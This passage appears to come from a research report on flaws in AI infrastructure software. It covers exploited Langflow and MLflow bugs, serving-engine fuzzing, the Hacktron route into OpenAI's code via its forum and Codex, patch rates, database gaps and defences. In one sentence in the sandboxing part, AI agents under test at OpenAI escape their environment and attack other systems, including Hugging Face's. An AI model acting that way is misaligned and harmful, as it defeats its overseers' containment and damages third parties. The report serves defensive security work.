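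The catalogue does contain other flaws in AI tools. CISA added a Langflow flaw with a score of 9.8 in May 2025 (The Hacker News, *Critical Langflow Flaw Added to CISA KEV List Amid Ongoing Exploitation Evidence*), another in July 2026 (ThaiCERT, 2026, *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow*), and a third that August (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws*). Wang and colleagues' scan had found only 40 public Langflow services that matched a known flaw. A low count in such a scan is little comfort, because new flaws can appear afterwards and attackers need only a few worthwhile targets.

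CISA added a flaw in MLflow to the catalogue on 19 August 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026). It was another server-side request forgery flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) lists it as published on 17 August, with a CVE number issued by GitHub, not huntr. In September CISA added flaws in LiteLLM and in Starlette, a general framework for Python web servers, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). On 23 November it added a path traversal flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*.

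So attackers do exploit the kinds of mistakes that huntr's researchers reported, in at least one case in a product where those researchers had found many. The June figure does not cover these later additions, but it still suggests that most of the flaws offered attackers less than other targets did. Huntr's published reports included working attacks that attackers could have copied, yet none of the flaws had reached the catalogue by then. Many are in small products such as Lunary and lollms-webui, which probably have few public installations worth attacking.

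The absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because CISA can list only attacks that somebody has noticed. Attackers had been inside Ray clusters for more than six months when Oligo made the first campaign public. A small company that runs an experiment tracker may have nobody watching for intruders.

### Serving engines

Wang and colleagues count few flaws in serving engines, but work from 2026 suggests that this partly reflects how people looked.

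A serving engine handles requests from many users at once. To save time, it stores the results of calculations on text it has already processed in a KV cache and reuses them when the same text comes up again. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested whether the engines vLLM and SGLang keep users apart under these conditions. Their program sent overlapping requests, varied the timing and cancellations, and watched for wrong answers, delays and crashes. It then replayed each suspicious sequence under controlled conditions to rule out ordinary variation in the model's output as the cause.

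Early tests of eight hours on each engine led to reports of 15 potential flaws. The engines' developers confirmed ten, and two received CVE numbers. In one, a request reused old cache data from another user's request, and the answer contained a value from that user's text. In another, a single unusual request to vLLM made other users wait more than a thousand times longer for their first word, and then stopped their answers. SGLang could crash when the server combined several valid requests into one batch.

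The attacker in these tests is an ordinary customer who sends properly formed requests. A tester who tries one request at a time would see nothing wrong, and the server may report no error. The familiar web attacks that produced much of huntr's record are poorly suited to finding such flaws, so the low count for serving engines is not good evidence that they are safer.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that a user logged in to a server running llama.cpp, an engine for running models on ordinary computers, could restore a conversation the server had saved for another user. The attack worked in all 200 trials. This is a more familiar kind of flaw, a missing ownership check like Lunary's. The researchers could also tell from the server's response time whether it had recently processed text with the same beginning, even over a long-distance connection. The code that reads model files did better in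 their tests. It neither crashed nor loaded a damaged file in more than 12 million attempts over 24 hours.

### Altered packages and stolen credentials

A CVE record normally describes a mistake in a genuine program. An attacker who steals a developer's password can upload a malicious version of a library under its usual name even if the library's own code has no mistake to report. Huntr's programme was not built to find such attacks, so its record doesn't show how common they are.

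The first ShadowRay campaign shows how a missing login on one company's Ray cluster could have endangered others that did not run Ray. On compromised machines, Oligo Security found Hugging Face tokens that allowed their holder to add models to a company's account or overwrite existing ones. An attacker could have used them to send a malicious model to everyone who trusted that account, though Oligo does not report that anyone did.

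### What the leading laboratories run

In July 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron got into OpenAI's internal code through its public discussion forum. rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe the route, none of which involved software for training or serving models:

1. The forum ran on Discourse, a widely used program that passed some uploaded images to a library called libheif. Debian's copy of libheif lacked a security fix, so a specially made image could run code on the forum's server.
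2. People could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. A mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system let the researchers, who now controlled the forum, take over the ChatGPT accounts of several employees.
3. An employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's code on GitHub. The researchers used it to propose a harmless change in OpenAI's main internal repository, as proof of access.

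The researchers had asked a Claude model to inspect the installed copy of libheif, and it found that the fix was missing. They reached OpenAI's code less than 72 hours after the first discovery. OpenAI confirmed a fix on its side about 14 hours after the first report and paid a $6,500 bounty. It added that its bounty programme had excluded tests against the forum and that the reward was only for the flaw in its own systems.

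A search of AI libraries would not have found this route, because the image library and the forum are ordinary software. But the damage was greater because employees had given an AI agent access to other services. rootxharsh and colleagues demonstrated access to source code but did not claim to have reached model weights or the machines that train models.

Outsiders know little about the systems AI laboratories use to train and serve models. Laboratories publish research and some information about their models, but they seldom say which versions of open-source tools they run, how they have modified them, or which systems can connect to one another. According to Oligo Security, Anyscale names OpenAI among the organisations that use Ray. This doesn't show whether OpenAI ever left a Ray dashboard open, and Oligo does not name it as a victim. Internet scans can't detect clusters on private networks.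 Huntr's record can show that a tool had a flaw, but not whether a particular laboratory was ever exposed to it.

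## Were the flaws fixed, and what protects against them?

In early 2025, Ayala and Garcia found fixes for 50.5% of the AI flaws in huntr's record that had a severity rating, compared with 99.7% of the flaws in other software. A change in what huntr made public probably explains much of this gap. The researchers take the gap as a sign that flaws in AI software are harder to patch, but most of the AI flaws are ordinary mistakes such as path traversal.

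### Why the comparison is misleading

The reports on other software come mostly from before huntr turned to AI. Ayala, Tung and Garcia write in *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) that outsiders could not view a reported flaw until the maintainers had provided a fix, and that unreviewed reports generally stayed private. Anyone collecting public reports from those years would therefore find almost only fixed flaws, even if huntr held many unfixed ones. The AI programme published reports after 90 days whether or not a fix existed. The 99.7% therefore doesn't show that maintainers of general software fix nearly every reported flaw.

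The 50.5% figure may understate the share of flaws that were fixed. Ayala and Garcia do not explain what they counted as a fix. Huntr asked maintainers to identify the code change that fixed a flaw, so a flaw could have looked unfixed if its maintainer fixed it without telling huntr. Some flaws had also been public for only a short time when the data collection ended.

The first version of Wang and colleagues' study provides a partial check, because it drew on advisories and code changes as well as huntr's reports. It found fixes for 300 of 529 flaws, or 56.7%. Most of those flaws came from huntr, so the two results are not independent, but they suggest that a large share of the flaws really lacked a fix.

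Huntr's rate is not unusual for open-source software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compares how often maintainers act on reports from different programmes. Within 90 days, maintainers fixed 71% of the reports from OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service, and 26% of those from syzbot, which tests the Linux kernel. Huntr's rate is well within this range, though the programmes differ too much to rank.

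The change in publication rules also affects the review times. Ayala and Garcia give an average of 85.7 days for AI reports, with 81.5% taking between one and three months. If they calculated these times from the submission and disclosure dates they collected, automatic publication would produce an average close to 90 days even if a maintainer had answered within a week. In the older collection, which also includes reports from another bounty platform, about half were closed within two weeks. AI maintainers may be slower, but these figures can't establish that.

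### Fixes that failed

Wang and colleagues examined 300 fixes and found that 24 (8%) failed, leading to 34 further flaws. Path traversal accounted for 11 of the failed fixes and 16 of the further flaws, including some of the repeated bypasses in MLflow. LlamaIndex had a similar problem with Python code written by a model. Its developers tried to block dangerous code by rejecting certain patterns, such as names containing underscores, but an attacker could get the model to write harmful code without underscores.

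The 8% includes only failures that somebody later found and reported, so the true rate is probably higher. But the reported rate is close to the rate in general software. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the flaw.

Keras, a library for building and training models, has had several such failures. Its safe mode is supposed to stop a model file from running code. OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025) describes how an attacker could get around the fix for an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-1550, by passing malicious arguments to Keras's own functions. CVE-2025-9905 followed a month later, with a number issued by Google rather than huntr. *CVE-2025-9905* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, explains that Keras ignored the safe-mode setting when it loaded files in the older .h5 format, which can contain pickled Python code. According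 to MITRE's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025), the flaw affected versions 3.0.0 to 3.11.2.

CVE-2025-9905 was a gap in the safeguard rather than a failed patch. Another flaw, CVE-2025-9906, also let a model file run code in safe mode, and Cybersecurity Help's *Safe mode and arbitrary code execution in Keras* (2025) attributes it to incomplete fixes for two earlier flaws. A user who had turned on safe mode and installed the first patch could still have been at risk from a malicious file.

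### Flaws missing from the NVD

Ayala and Garcia also found that 44.4% of the CVE numbers for AI flaws had no entry in the NVD, compared with about 1.5% in the older collection. They attribute the difference partly to NIST, which runs the NVD, falling behind in 2024.

Some records may also be missing because organisations reserved CVE numbers and then failed to publish the records. Ayala, Tung and Garcia asked MITRE, which operates the CVE Program, about 47 missing entries from their older data. MITRE attributed 27 to delays by the organisations responsible for publishing them. If the same thing happened in the AI programme, huntr caused part of the gap.

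A missing advisory entry can leave other projects exposed for years. A critical flaw in dompdf, a library that turns web pages into PDF files, received a CVE number in October 2021. Two years later, the CVE record was still unpublished, and GitHub's advisory database had no entry for the flaw. Of 100 popular projects that used dompdf, 61 supported only versions with the flaw.

Suppose a company's AI tools contain 20 flaws with huntr CVE numbers. At Ayala and Garcia's rates, about nine would have no NVD entry (20 × 0.444 = 8.9), so a scanner that relies on the NVD would miss them. About ten would have no recorded fix (20 × 0.495 = 9.9).

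Of the 20 flaws, anywhere from zero to nine could have neither an entry nor a fix, since nine lack an entry and ten lack a fix. Multiplying the two rates gives 22%, or four or five flaws, but that estimate is correct only if the two problems are unrelated. They may be related, because an active maintainer might both fix a flaw and make sure that the databases list it. The rates also describe different groups. The 44.4% applies to flaws with CVE numbers, while the 49.5% applies to flaws with severity ratings, whether or not they have a CVE number.

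Since then, even flaws with an NVD entry have become easier to miss. According to The Hacker News (2026), NIST decided to limit its analysis after CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026 it has prioritised flaws in the KEV catalogue, in software the US federal government uses, and in software an executive order defines as critical. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that NIST still lists other flaws but does not automatically add severity scores or product data to them. A scanner that needs this product data to recognise affected software can miss those flaws.

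None of huntr's CVE records was in the KEV catalogue in June 2026. Flaws in widely used libraries might still qualify because the government uses those libraries, but flaws in a small chat front end probably would not.

### What protects against each kind of flaw

Only maintainers can remove a flaw from the software, for example by adding a missing ownership check. The people who operate the software and the companies that depend on it can limit who reaches a flaw and how much damage an attack does.

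| Defence | What it protects against | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Login required by default | Strangers using a server | Maintainers |
| Isolated network | Attacks from the internet | Operators |
| Weights-only formats and loaders | Model files that run code | Maintainers, and companies choosing models |
| Model scanners | Known kinds of malicious model file | Model-sharing sites, and companies downloading models |
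| Sandboxed loading | Harmful code in model files or written by a model | Operators |
| Narrow credentials | Further damage after a break-in | Operators |
| Inventories checked against several databases | Known flaws in installed software | Companies that depend on the software |

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 defences against software flaws in general. Only memory-safe languages, which prevent many errors in how a program uses memory, received the top grade. Such errors fell from 76% of flaws in the Android platform in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. But this defence would prevent few of the flaws in huntr's record, because about 73% of the flaws in Wang and colleagues' collection are in projects written mainly in Python or JavaScript, which are already memory-safe.

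The ShadowRay attacks are strong evidence for requiring a login by default. But a login does not stop one user from abusing another's data. In Lunary, former members of an organisation could still read and change its prompt templates with their old access tokens. ClearML, an experiment tracker, had a flaw that let a malicious web page send requests through a logged-in visitor's browser, using the visitor's credentials.

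**Network isolation** is essential for tools such as Ray and Dask, whose purpose is to run other people's code. It might not have stopped the ClearML attack, since the victim's browser may already be inside the private network. Server-side request forgery can also bypass isolation. Lbath and colleagues found government advice on isolating systems that cannot receive patches, but no measured results.

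**Weights-only formats and loaders.** The safetensors format stores a model's numbers and a description of them, but no code. PyTorch also has a weights-only mode, which reads pickle files but permits only approved functions and types. Either removes the usual pickle attack, but a model often comes with other files, and a safe format for the weights doesn't prevent attacks through those. The chat front end lollms-webui could run code from a model's chat template. TorchServe, a serving engine, had a path traversal flaw in how it unpacked model archives, so a malicious archive could overwrite files on the server.

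Model scanners look for signs of harmful code in a model file, such as a call to a function that runs system commands. The Transformers attack described earlier bypassed such scanning. A scanner that searches for known dangerous functions could also miss an attack like the Keras one, which misused the library's own functions. These two cases don't show how often scanners fail.

**Sandboxed loading.** A sandbox runs a program with restricted access to files, networks and other programs. It can limit the damage from malicious code that a scanner missed, or from code that a model wrote. The best evidence for sandboxing comes from web browsers. After Chrome began to isolate websites from one another, reports of one type of attack between sites fell from nine to two in six months. Sandboxes can have flaws, however. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used an unknown flaw to escape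 their environment, then attacked several systems, including Hugging Face's.

**Narrow credentials.** The Hugging Face tokens exposed in the first ShadowRay campaign would have been much less useful to attackers if they had allowed only downloads. A path traversal flaw exposes fewer files if the server's account can open only the model folder. The reasoning is sound, but Lbath and colleagues found no study that measured the benefit of limiting privileges.

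A company needs an inventory of the library versions it runs, including copies inside other tools, such as the outdated Gradio in ChuanhuChatGPT. It should check this inventory against several vulnerability databases, but these often copy from one another. In late 2023, 99.3% of GitHub's advisories referred to the National Vulnerability Database. GitHub alerted dependent projects only about advisories it had reviewed, and more than 197,000 were unreviewed in September 2023.

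Finding a flaw helps only if someone installs the fix. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, projects accepted 65% of automated security updates, and only 3% of the updates broke the software's build. Many companies could therefore apply such updates automatically after testing them.

### Who will repair the next flaws?

Organisations published 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025. Records naming an AI system as a finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290. Both AI counts are minimums, because most records do not name the tool used.

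Repairs have not kept up with reports. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 165 (5%) of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them directly, and 25% of those that an outside firm had reviewed first. They had fixed 94% of the 87 reports from Google's Big Sleep, an AI system. Selecting reports carefully may raise the fix rate, but the programmes also differ in the software they test and the age of their reports. The syzbot figures show that maintainers were already leaving most bulk reports unfixed before AI-written ones arrived.

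Bounties paid little for repairs. In Ayala, Tung and Garcia's sample from the older collection, researchers earned an average of $56.67 for reporting a flaw that received a CVE number, while the average payment for fixing one was $4.95.

AI can also help with repairs. Lbath and colleagues report that maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from one programme that used AI with human review. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, found that maintainers increasingly use AI to investigate code and recommend fixes, but that they follow up less on bugs that AI discovered.

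A published patch can help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong in the old version. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned browser patches into working attacks within hours. Public records do not yet show attackers moving faster. Among flaws that CISA added to the KEV catalogue within 90 days of their CVE record, the median time from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Attackers may not yet use AI widely, or the catalogue may miss what they do. Either way, operators would be unwise to count on having weeks to install a fix.

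With the open-source programme closed, Huntr advised maintainers to move to alternatives such as GitHub Security Advisories, which let researchers report a flaw privately on a project's own GitHub page. Larger organisations such as Apache have their own reporting channels. GitHub warns that if a project has no security policy, a researcher will probably try to contact the maintainer privately, but may describe the flaw in a public post.

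None of these routes fully replaces huntr, which handled unanswered reports and made unfixed flaws public. On GitHub, maintainers decide when to publish an advisory, so a flaw in an abandoned project may stay private unless the researcher discloses it.

Keeping a flaw private also protects users less when several people can find it independently. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed secrecy period ended. Linux maintainers now ask researchers to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.
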